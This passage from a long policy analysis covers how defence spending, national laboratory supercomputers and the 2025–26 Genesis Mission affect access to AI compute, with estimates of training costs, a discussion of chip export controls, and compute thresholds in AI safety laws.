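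Ruttan picked technologies that had become important, so these cases can't show how often military programmes produce nothing useful. He also acknowledges that hardly anyone has compared the costs with the benefits. The evidence is more convincing that military funding made these technologies available sooner. In the 1970s, for example, the Defense Department tried and failed to interest the telephone company AT&T in taking over the ARPANET, so government involvement wasn't simply keeping private companies out.

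### Whether civilian funding would have done as much

Even if all five technologies would have come later without military money, a civilian agency with the same budget might have done as well by choosing projects for their civilian value and publishing the results. Moretti and colleagues say they don't compare defence research with other public research, but they do compare direct grants with tax relief. They estimate that the $11.3 billion a year the United States spends on its research tax credit raises total research by $14.2 billion, and that spending the same amount on grants would raise it by $30.7 billion. They call this calculation very uncertain, and it doesn't show that the grants should go to defence companies.

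Some historical evidence suggests that civilian agencies can play the same role. NASA placed the Apollo orders, and NSF paid for the early academic network. OSRD worked for the armed forces, but civilian scientists ran it.

Ruttan's answer is mainly political. In the United States, only agriculture and health have won lasting public support for developing commercial technology, while civilian programmes for industry have struggled to survive. It is hard to imagine Congress paying for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, without the fear that Germany would build one first. Apollo's funding also depended on competition with the Soviet Union. Ruttan also thinks private investors will rarely wait 20 or 30 years for a return. The enormous private spending on AI computers since he wrote weakens that point, although AI companies have built on computers and networks that governments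 paid for much earlier.

If a government is going to spend the money on defence anyway, any civilian gains are a bonus, and it makes sense to design contracts that increase them. If it has an extra billion dollars and wants to give more civilians access to computing, it should compare a defence programme with buying computers for universities. None of these studies suggests that the defence programme would do better.

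### Secrecy and specialised products

Defence companies have often found it difficult to sell to civilians. In *Cold War Armory*, Heinrich (2002) studied military contractors in Silicon Valley. The largest, Lockheed, had 20,000 employees and $5.1 billion in defence sales in 1990. About half of its revenue came from programmes so secret that the government didn't officially acknowledge them. The Pentagon often stopped companies from selling sensitive technology, and Lockheed's experience with spy satellites left it badly prepared to compete in commercial communications satellites.

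Varian Associates, which made microwave tubes for radar, relied on military customers for 65% of its sales when the Pentagon cut its orders in 1963. The company lost $1 million the next year. To depend less on military orders, it bought other businesses and reduced the military share of its sales to 46% by 1966, but it made another large loss in 1971. Later managers raised the military share back to 60%. A neighbouring company, Watkins-Johnson, concentrated on electronic warfare equipment and stayed profitable.

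Heinrich gives several reasons for these difficulties. Military customers wanted higher performance than most civilians needed. They also often let companies renegotiate prices years after signing a contract, so managers had little practice controlling costs. Chip makers did better because they could sell large numbers of standard parts to anyone. Pentagon research money also helped a later generation of start-ups in the area. Civilians may therefore have gained more from the skills and research that military money paid for than from the weapons makers' attempts to sell to them.

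More recent evidence suggests that contract terms make a large difference. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied US Air Force research awards to small companies. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specifies the product it wants, while in an open one, companies propose their own ideas. From 2018 the Air Force ran both kinds at the same time, which allowed Howell and colleagues to compare companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost the same competition. These companies are probably similar in most other ways, so later differences between them are likely to come from the award.

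Open awards led to more commercial innovation, and the armed forces adopted more of the resulting technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but tied companies more closely to the award programme. Howell and colleagues found evidence that openness itself helped, apart from any tendency of open competitions to attract better companies. The results come from small companies that only just won or lost, so they may not apply to a contract for a fighter jet or a supercomputer. But they suggest that a government can get more civilian benefit from some defence contracts without making them less useful to the military.

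### More research doesn't always mean wider access

Research spending, patents and productivity can all rise while very few people gain access to a technology. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and an industry can become more productive because one large company improves. Conversely, the Air Force made GPS receivers far more useful to farmers and drivers, but little of that benefit would appear in figures for the aerospace industry.

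Nearly half of OSRD's wartime contract money went to MIT, Harvard and Caltech, and many contracts let the recipients keep the patent rights. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected at the time. He wanted the public to own the patents and the government to spread research money more widely. When Gross and Sampat separated the 5% of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s from the rest, they found that OSRD's whole long-term effect came from that 5%.

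Access can also get worse when the technology hasn't changed. The US government's Landsat satellites had photographed the Earth's surface since 1972, and environmental researchers relied on the images. In 1985 a private company took over and raised the price of an image from $400 to $4,000. According to Ruttan, academics and independent users could no longer afford the images, which left government agencies and businesses as the main customers. Congress reversed the policy in 1992.

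## When commercial computing leads and defence follows

In 1963 the American government bought about 94% of the integrated circuits that the country's manufacturers shipped. By the late 1990s its nuclear weapons laboratories were building the world's fastest computers out of commercial processors. When technology moves from military to civilian use, it is called spin-off, and the reverse is called spin-on. Most of the AI hardware that weapons laboratories now use is spin-on, so the cases from the 1960s are only a partial guide to what defence money can do for civilians today.

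### Why the weapons laboratories gave up custom machines

In 1989 Eugene Brooks, a researcher at Livermore, gave a conference talk called "Attack of the Killer Micros". The "micros" were the microprocessors in personal computers and workstations, and Brooks wanted to use large numbers of these cheap chips in place of a few specialised processors. Livermore bought a machine with 64 microprocessors and soon doubled its size, according to McCoy, Clouse and Neely's *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*.

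The end of the Cold War made cheap processors more attractive. Livermore's computing centre shrank from 225 staff in 1989 to 132 in 1992, and money for new machines slowed. One official showed managers a chart that put the laboratory's computing capability slightly below Finland's. The United States also stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so the laboratories had to rely on simulation to judge whether ageing weapons still worked. In the mid-1990s the Energy Department started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to get computers powerful enough for these simulations.

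ASCI assembled its machines from small commercial parts. Messina's *The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative* explains that these parts needed less invention and that a large commercial market kept them cheap. It adds that other scientists could use what the laboratories learned about connecting the parts, whereas a computer designed from scratch for weapons work would help others only if someone built a second one. The first ASCI machine, at Sandia National Laboratories in 1997, had about 9,000 Intel Pentium Pro processors, the same kind Intel sold for office computers.

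The projected savings were large. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *From Kilobytes to Petabytes in 50 Years* (March 2002) compared one machine the laboratory owned with two it planned to install around 2004. ASCI White had cost about $9 million for each trillion operations per second. For the same speed, Purple, which would also use workstation processors, would cost $3 million, and BlueGene/L, which would use low-power processors designed for embedding in other products, would cost about $0.1 million. The fall from White to Purple is roughly what four years of ordinary progress would produce. The 30-fold difference between Purple and BlueGene/L, which were due at about the same time, came from the choice of parts. But the figures for the two planned machines were forecasts by people who wanted to buy BlueGene/L, and the laboratory acknowledged that it didn't yet know whether its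 programs would run well on 65,000 small processors.

The laboratories still paid for things the market didn't supply. No ordinary customer needed to connect thousands of processors, so in 1998 ASCI awarded four American computer companies more than $50 million over four years to develop fast links for a machine with 10,000 processors. Messina says the companies wouldn't otherwise have done this work in time, although they expected it to help their future products. Modern AI clusters also depend on fast links between thousands of processors.

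Civilian researchers fell further behind the defence laboratories in computing power. Each of the first ASCI machines was up to 20 times as powerful as anything at the NSF centres when it arrived, whereas five years earlier the best campus machine had been at least half as powerful as the best at Los Alamos. But universities could copy the method on a smaller scale. Researchers at NASA and Energy Department laboratories had been linking ordinary PCs into clusters with Linux, a free operating system that they could modify, and manufacturers began selling similar systems, according to Route Fifty's *Tera Rex* (1999). A department that could not afford a Cray could start with sixteen PCs and add more later.

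### From games to general computing

A video game has to calculate the colour of a million or more pixels dozens of times a second, and the arithmetic for one pixel is much the same as for the next. Graphics chips therefore have many simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. Nvidia's GeForce 256, which Dally and Keckler call the first GPU, came out in 1999 and did only graphics. As games became more elaborate, chip makers let programmers write short programs, called shaders, to control how surfaces looked. Scientists then found that they could do other calculations on a graphics chip by expressing them as shading operations.

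A group at Stanford University created Brook, a programming language that let people use graphics chips for other calculations without writing them as graphics operations. Brook described a calculation as a small set of operations applied to a long stream of data, which suits a chip with many parallel units. Ian Buck, who developed Brook as a doctoral project, joined Nvidia in 2004 and started CUDA, the software that has let people program Nvidia's chips for general purposes since 2006.

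Defence money paid for some of this research. In *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation*, a talk to the board that oversees NSF, Dally (2025) lists three projects funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency: parallel computers at Caltech and MIT, and work on stream processing in 1997. The Energy Department funded the next step, a design for a "streaming supercomputer" at Stanford. Dally, now Nvidia's chief scientist, led that project, and Brook came out of it. Buck told Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* that many of its ideas influenced how graphics chips could be improved for general computing.

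Both men have reason to think well of their own research, and Dally was making a case for public funding. But Buck's move from the project to Nvidia clearly links the two. It is harder to say how much credit belongs to defence spending, because the Energy Department pays for civilian science as well as weapons work, and companies contributed too. In *Stream Programming Environments*, Hanrahan (2004) thanks DARPA, the Energy Department, the chip makers ATI, IBM and Nvidia, and the games console maker Sony for funding. Without the public money, general-purpose computing on graphics chips would probably have come later, but scientists were already attempting it and the chips already existed.

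Hanrahan told a workshop in 2004 that games and media drove the market for the chips, and that as a result "a $50 high-performance parallel-computer is shipping with every PC". Using them for general-purpose computing still wasn't an obvious business. Members of the Stanford group founded a company, PeakStream, to pursue it. AMD supported PeakStream but turned to other priorities, according to the IEEE Computer Society, and Google bought PeakStream in 2007. Nvidia continued to pursue general-purpose computing, and in 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two of its gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image classifier that persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks.

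The government then bought the same technology. In 2012, Oak Ridge National Laboratory installed Titan, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips, and later its successor, Summit. Livermore's current supercomputer for weapons work, El Capitan, uses chips from AMD. Nvidia added features that scientists wanted, such as more precise arithmetic and better protection against errors, so the laboratories influenced the product, although it already had a market.

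### What the games market supplied

Designing an advanced chip costs a great deal before the first one is sold. If a design costs $500 million, it adds $50 to the cost of each card in a run of ten million gaming cards, but $50,000 to each of the 10,000 processors in one government supercomputer. A weapons laboratory could pay that once, but not every year or two, and few universities could afford the resulting processors.

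Military orders created volume in the 1960s, when the whole industry was small. But the armed forces need a limited number of missiles, and they keep using the same electronics for decades. Millions of gamers bought new graphics cards every few years, compared prices and speeds, and switched brands if a rival's card was better. Because the cards were sold in shops, a graduate student could get the newest parallel processor without an allocation, a security clearance or a grant.

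That source of cheap hardware has become less important. Companies now design the leading AI chips for data centres, and the biggest buyers are hyperscalers that will pay tens of thousands of dollars per chip. The commercial market still leads, but its typical customer is no longer someone with a few hundred dollars to spend.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Energy Department leads it through its 17 national laboratories, three of which (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) are responsible for nuclear weapons. The mission is only partly a defence programme, since national security is one of three official aims, alongside energy and basic science. The War Department, as the administration calls the Defense Department, joined in the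 summer of 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

Commercial companies supply nearly all of the technology. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at an event in May 2026 that the government would neither design nor build the biggest new machines, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). At the same event Buck, by then an Nvidia vice president, said Argonne National Laboratory would get the same building blocks that all the major AI laboratories use.

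Argonne's first machine, Equinox, comes from a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood estimates that it has about 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which are equivalent to roughly 25,000 H100s. That is two and a half times the size of the academic machine Horizon, and about 1.4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Oak Ridge's Lux machine has a similar number of AMD chips. Both laboratories will get more machines.

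The Energy Department's supercomputers are listed at about 230 megawatts in total in slides on the Idaho National Laboratory website. That is about an eighth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and the department also has to simulate weapons, fusion and the climate. It is enough power for roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents if all the chips are as efficient as Nvidia's GB200. The slides also give a total speed of more than 4 zettaFLOPS (4 × 10^21 operations per second). Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than OpenAI's entire fleet and far too many for 230 megawatts. The electricity figure is a better guide because the speed figure counts "low precision" operations, probably in formats even shorter than 8 bits, and may include planned machines.

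The American Science Cloud is software meant to make all this usable. At present a researcher may find data at one laboratory, a suitable model at another and free computing time at a third, each with its own accounts and rules. The new platform, led by Oak Ridge, offers a common catalogue of data and models, and services for training, fine-tuning and running models at several sites. The work involved is one reason small teams don't use free machines, and the platform could save them a lot of it, though it adds no chips.

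### Who can take part

The main way to get access is to win a Genesis award. Universities, companies, non-profits and national laboratories can all apply, usually as teams, but the project has to address one of the Department of Energy's chosen challenges, such as fusion, critical minerals or the power grid. The National AI Research Resource, by contrast, lets academics propose almost any AI project. Small Genesis awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months and large ones $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to slides the department presented in March 2026. Companies must pay at least 20% of the cost of research and 50% of the cost of demonstrations, according to Granted (2026), a service for grant seekers.

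In July the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The projects involve 342 institutions, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The project teams get access to supercomputers, commercial AI models and software for building agents. By October the total had reached 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

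Companies and philanthropies can also join a consortium, which had 41 such members in July. The Department of Energy (2026) said that consortium members had committed more than $800 million in computing time, cloud credits, access to models, expertise and money, but didn't give a breakdown. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that Microsoft's share is $60 million, of which $40 million is cloud and AI credits over three years and the rest is engineering help and support. Burt calls this "a mere drop in the bucket". At late-2026 rents, $40 million would pay for a little over 500 H100s for those three years. Even if the whole $800 million were computing time over the same period, it would pay for 10,000 or 11,000 H100s, about as much computing as Horizon provides. The true figure must be lower, since some commitments are staff time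 and companies may be valuing their credits at list prices.

### What the partnerships cost

Oak Ridge is leasing Lux instead of buying it. The laboratory operates the machine and provides the building, electricity, cooling and data. When the Energy Department announced the partnership with AMD in October 2025, it planned for companies to supply the machines and capital, and for both sides to share the computing power. This gets a machine running quickly because the department can make a deal without a long procurement process. But the number of chips overstates what researchers gain. If a partner kept half the computing power of a machine like Equinox, scientists would have the equivalent of 12,500 H100s instead of 25,000.

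Lockwood mainly criticises the mission's funding. The mission began without new money, and Lockwood's understanding is that the $293 million for the 2026 awards came from the budgets of other research offices, whose researchers then had to compete to win it back. An earlier package of $320 million included $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific software programme, and $16 million for a fusion experiment. Lockwood also says that proposals essentially had to include a company, that the company had to sign a binding commitment when a non-binding letter used to be enough, and that it's unclear what the companies get in return.

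*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, gives partial support. It says most of the money came from the department's regular budget or the laboratories' own research funds, though some came from the large budget act of 2025. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputes reports that the office is diverting research funds. Wilkinson (2026) writes in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Gil has spent months asking Congress for more money.

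In July the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser said on the same day that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Much of the $5 billion may therefore be money that scientists would otherwise have received for other work. A chemist who loses an ordinary grant is worse off without a Genesis award, and one who wins an award has more access to computing but less freedom to choose what to study.

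### What the Pentagon buys

The Defense Department buys AI from the same companies that supply businesses and consumers. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks, after negotiations with Anthropic broke down over limits that Anthropic wanted on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. For general computing, the department signed a contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022 that lets it spend up to $9 billion by 2028.

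These figures are ceilings, and actual spending may be much lower. The four contracts from 2025 total at most $800 million, about what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure each week in the third quarter of 2026. The cloud contract averages at most $1.6 billion a year, or about two weeks of Anthropic's spending. Fairchild needed Apollo's orders badly enough to change how it made chips, but a frontier developer can afford to lose a $200 million contract, which makes it hard for the Pentagon to insist on terms that would help other users.

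### How defence money could still widen access

Sharing machines is the most direct way to widen access. In 1996 Livermore bought an unclassified computer for its staff who didn't work on weapons, and let each research programme buy a share. For $100,000, a programme got a tenth of a $1 million machine until the machine was retired, and the laboratory paid for staff and maintenance. The arrangement was well established by 2001, and Los Alamos and Sandia later set up their own versions. Genesis goes further by admitting outsiders, including 142 universities in its first round, and will probably help those teams a good deal. But a civilian agency could share the same chips under looser rules, and Gil's long appeal suggests that a link to defence doesn't guarantee money from Congress.

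Funding new kinds of chip could matter more, though it would take longer. The $50 million that ASCI spent on connections and the grants behind stream processing were tiny next to what companies spend now, and both went to problems that companies weren't yet solving. A laboratory's order for 10,000 chips barely affects Nvidia, but it could keep a start-up in business until it finds commercial customers. Cerebras and Groq, which design unusual AI chips, are among the 24 organisations that signed memorandums, although these aren't orders for chips.

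The conditions that made integrated circuits easy to transfer would largely hold for AI chips too, because a civilian laboratory can use the same chip as a military one if the maker is free to sell it. But military and civilian customers don't always want the same thing. Weapons simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which commercial designers increasingly neglect, so the weapons laboratories may spend their money on preserving it. That would help climate scientists but do little for anyone training a language model. Civilian benefits can also take a long time to arrive, as in the eleven years between the Energy Department's grant to Stanford and AlexNet.

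A government could also guarantee demand for power stations and chip factories. Cloud companies borrow against five-year contracts. A defence ministry could sign longer ones and is very unlikely to go bankrupt. The national laboratories already have land, electricity and cooling, which is what Oak Ridge contributes to Lux. But buyers willing to sign long contracts aren't scarce in 2026, as Anthropic's leases show. The Energy Department's 280,000 H100-equivalents are around 2% of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025, so its orders can't move the market as government orders did in 1963. A guarantee might still make a difference to a narrow bottleneck, such as one type of memory or electrical equipment. The extra supply would go to whoever paid most, so small users would benefit only if prices fell.

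### How it could narrow access

While chips are scarce, a defence purchase leaves fewer for others. The Energy Department's machines make up around 2% of the total, so they can't have caused much of the rise in chip rents during 2026. Those it shares with universities only move computing from one group of civilians to another. A purchase has more effect in a smaller market. Small renters already struggled to find chips in the spring, so an urgent military order for a few thousand could have left start-ups with none to rent. That risk would grow if armed forces began running AI agents on the scale that companies do.

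Classification could do more lasting damage. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons runs a separate application process for the security topics in Genesis, and the American Science Cloud will vet its users. Secrecy also makes the machines harder to run. In the mid-1990s Livermore moved a new British-made computer to its classified side before engineers had fixed its faults. Most of the manufacturer's engineers were British citizens, so staff had to escort them whenever they worked on it.

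Weapons laboratories used to pass old machines on to civilians, as Livermore did when it gave the fusion centre its first computer. McCoy and colleagues say that security rules now largely prohibit moving a classified computer to unclassified use, partly because the memory of modern machines is more complicated. Computers meant for civilians therefore have to be unclassified from the start.

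## Who can train large models, and what follows for safety

An unclassified supercomputer can train a large model only if its managers can spare enough chip-hours. The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives an estimate of how many that is:

chip-hours = (6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

An H100 chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. At 40% utilisation, the chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour.

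Renting an H100 cost a little under $3 an hour in late 2026, so $3 is a fair round number. Advertised prices were higher. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives November medians of $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 for reserved chips.

| Training run | Operations | H100-hours | Rent at $3 an hour | Time on all of Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 83 | $250 | 30 seconds |
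| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | 58,000 | $175,000 | 6 hours |
| Roughly the size of GPT-4's run | 2 × 10^25 | 14 million | $42 million | 57 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 650 million | $2 billion | 7.4 years |

The times in the last column assume that a training run can use every chip on the machine efficiently, which is certainly not true for a model with a billion parameters.

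The rents in the table are for a run that goes well. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model can be used to check them, because the project's compute and hardware are both public. The formula gives 1.9 million H100-hours for the model's 2.7 × 10^24 operations. The run used 792 newer chips for about 80 days, equivalent to 3.8 million H100-hours, so utilisation was nearer 20% than the formula's 40%. The mixture-of-experts design probably contributed, because it makes chips exchange more data. A newcomer may need to budget for twice the rents in the table.

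Frontier developers pay less for each operation. On the five-year contracts that big customers sign, an H100-equivalent costs roughly $0.90 to $1.80 an hour, which would put GPT-6 Astra's run at $0.6–1.2 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's data at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's. The data stop in July 2026, before Astra came out. They also count only electricity and the share of the hardware's cost that a run uses up, so the estimate should be lower than one based on rent.

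### What each kind of organisation could train in 90 days

| Who | H100-equivalents | Value at $3 an hour | Operations in 90 days | Comparable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 4 | $26,000 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens |
| Start-up with $10 million | 1,540 | $10 million | 4.8 × 10^24 | Slightly smaller than Kimi K2.5's |
| National machine (all of Horizon) | 10,100 | $65 million | 3.1 × 10^25 | One and a half times GPT-4's |
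| Frontier developer (a fifth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025) | 349,000 | $2.3 billion | 1.1 × 10^27 | Slightly larger than GPT-6 Astra's |

The typical published paper on foundation models uses four chips. A group with four H100s could train the billion-parameter model in under a day but would need 20 months to train the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model needs only about half of one maximum-size job on Horizon, so an allocation there makes a real difference to such a group.

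Horizon's managers could complete a training run of GPT-4's size only by turning away all other users for two months. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that the largest commercial site could do over 20 such runs every month and expected that number to more than double by the end of 2026.

A start-up with $10 million could nearly pay for the final training run of Kimi K2.5, which was about half a year behind the frontier when it came out in early 2026. Very few start-ups with that much money have produced a comparable model, because the final run is a small part of a developer's costs.

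### Experiments, staff and data

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked out how OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai divided their research compute. They applied the formula above to each company's released models and compared the result with its total spending on research compute. The figures for OpenAI come from press reports, and those for the other two from their share-offering documents.

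| Company | Research compute spending over one year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. At these shares, a developer spends between $190 million and $440 million on research compute for every $42 million it spends on final runs. The shares are rough because all three depend on assumptions about rent and utilisation, and MiniMax's drops to about 12% without its video model, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess.

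Reinforcement learning makes each operation more expensive because the model spends most of its time producing attempts at tasks, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% for this stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. An operation costs four times as much at 10% utilisation as at 40%.

Research compute was in turn only 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on it, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. For Z.ai the share was 59% in the first half of the year. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). The start-up with $10 million could therefore pay for its final run or for nearly 30 such researchers for a year, but not both. It would also have to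 buy or build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, since little good public data exists.

Followers should be able to skip some experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share spent on final training runs fits this, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Copying can be quick, as when a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy published methods too, which reduces the advantage followers get from copying.

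Distillation helps followers more. DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one. This may be too cautious, since Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with far less than a tenth of the compute, though Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient.

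### Export controls

American export controls may prevent a developer outside the United States from buying chips it can afford. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, began permitting sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026 under certain conditions. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The policy covers chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, so it excludes Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

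Exporters must certify that enough of the chips remain available in the United States and that making them for China won't take factory capacity from American customers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An independent US laboratory must test the chips first. President Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the country, which works as an export fee, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). If sellers passed on the whole fee, a Chinese developer's budget would buy 20% fewer chips.

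Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. They also need one to ship the chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

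News reports disagree about when the rule takes effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says after 90 days. Different parts of the rule may start at different times.

The controls don't make one very large training run impossible. Chinese companies have 5% of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100-equivalents. If those chips were all in one place and otherwise idle, they could do the arithmetic for GPT-6 Astra in about four weeks. In practice many companies share them, and most are presumably busy with customers' requests and other research. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A shortage of chips therefore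 mainly limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve. That is still a serious handicap, because experiments take most of the research compute.

The November rule may also affect people it isn't aimed at. A data centre in São Paulo that wants advanced chips for Brazilian universities now has to wait for its supplier to get a licence. The data centre's customers can probably still rent chips in the United States, but that doesn't help a hospital or ministry that has to keep its data in Brazil.

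### Time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues base a safety argument on the access and performance effects. Dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons, probably require a very capable model, so the developers with the most compute should encounter them first. As efficiency improves, more people can train models with the same capabilities, even if the first developer never releases its model. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time in between a critical period. The leading developer can use it to warn governments and help build defences, for example by using its model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

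How long the period lasts depends on how the capability spreads. The start-up with $10 million can afford about 1/196 of the operations in GPT-6 Astra's run. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the same budget will be enough to train an equally good model after about 3.8 years. Anyone can get a comparable model sooner if a richer company publishes one. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. Epoch AI expects any new frontier capability to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

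Governments should therefore plan for months rather than years. The delay between finishing a model and releasing it may add some time, but only if the developer tests the model early and shares the results.

Some dangerous capabilities may emerge without warning. Heim and Pilz note that a specialised model of how viruses interact with their hosts could help someone develop a biological weapon, even if the model took little compute to train. A small laboratory could build such a model before any frontier developer did, so watching the largest companies wouldn't reveal it.

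### Laws based on size

Several laws single out the biggest developers for the reason Pilz and colleagues give. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act applies the same revenue limit from 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, for presuming that a model poses "systemic risks".

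At $3 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $210 million and would occupy all of Horizon for more than nine months. The American laws therefore do not affect universities and small companies, which is a good reason to write them this way. This approach also keeps the number of covered developers small enough for a state agency to know each of them.

The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is growing quickly, however. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to pass that threshold. Three months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators will have to supervise many more models or keep raising the threshold, as officials did with export limits on supercomputers in the 1990s.

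Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are both under the European and American compute thresholds, even though Kimi K2.5 performs about as well as Grok 4. GLM-5's developer, Z.ai, is also below the revenue threshold, with revenue of $27 million in the first half of 2025. Laws like SB 53 cover the companies likely to reach a dangerous capability first, but miss some of those most likely to publish a model with that capability a few months later.

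A fixed compute threshold also allows more capable models each year as algorithms improve. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 annually, a training run just under 10^26 operations in late 2027 will produce as good a model as 2.8 × 10^26 would today. Newer models don't always need larger runs, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5.

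Outsiders often can't tell whether a model's training compute exceeds a legal threshold. Epoch AI, for example, had to infer the training compute of Claude 3 Opus from test scores. Revenue is easier to verify. A law that requires only reports and published plans does little harm if it covers a few harmless models, so size is a reasonable way to choose who must report, even though it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is.

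### Whether concentration is itself the danger

Oversight is easier when there are only a few large developers, but there is an argument that this concentration is dangerous in itself. If only three or four companies can train the most capable models, they decide who may use those models, what the models refuse to do, and how much everyone else learns about the models' faults. A mistake in one company's training method can affect hundreds of millions of people. These companies can also keep their best models to themselves and use them to speed up their research, which could widen their lead even if rivals' share of the chips stays the same.

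The figures partly support this worry. The five leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they don't control the supply of chips. But only a handful of organisations can pay for a $2 billion training run and the experiments behind it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Sharing public machines more widely would do little to reduce the concentration of power among leading AI developers. Even if a government reserved a computer like Horizon for one project, it could train only a model far smaller than theirs, and a public rival at the frontier would cost billions of dollars a year. For anyone worried about this concentration, rules on how the leading developers behave and inspections by outsiders are likely to achieve more per dollar than another academic supercomputer.

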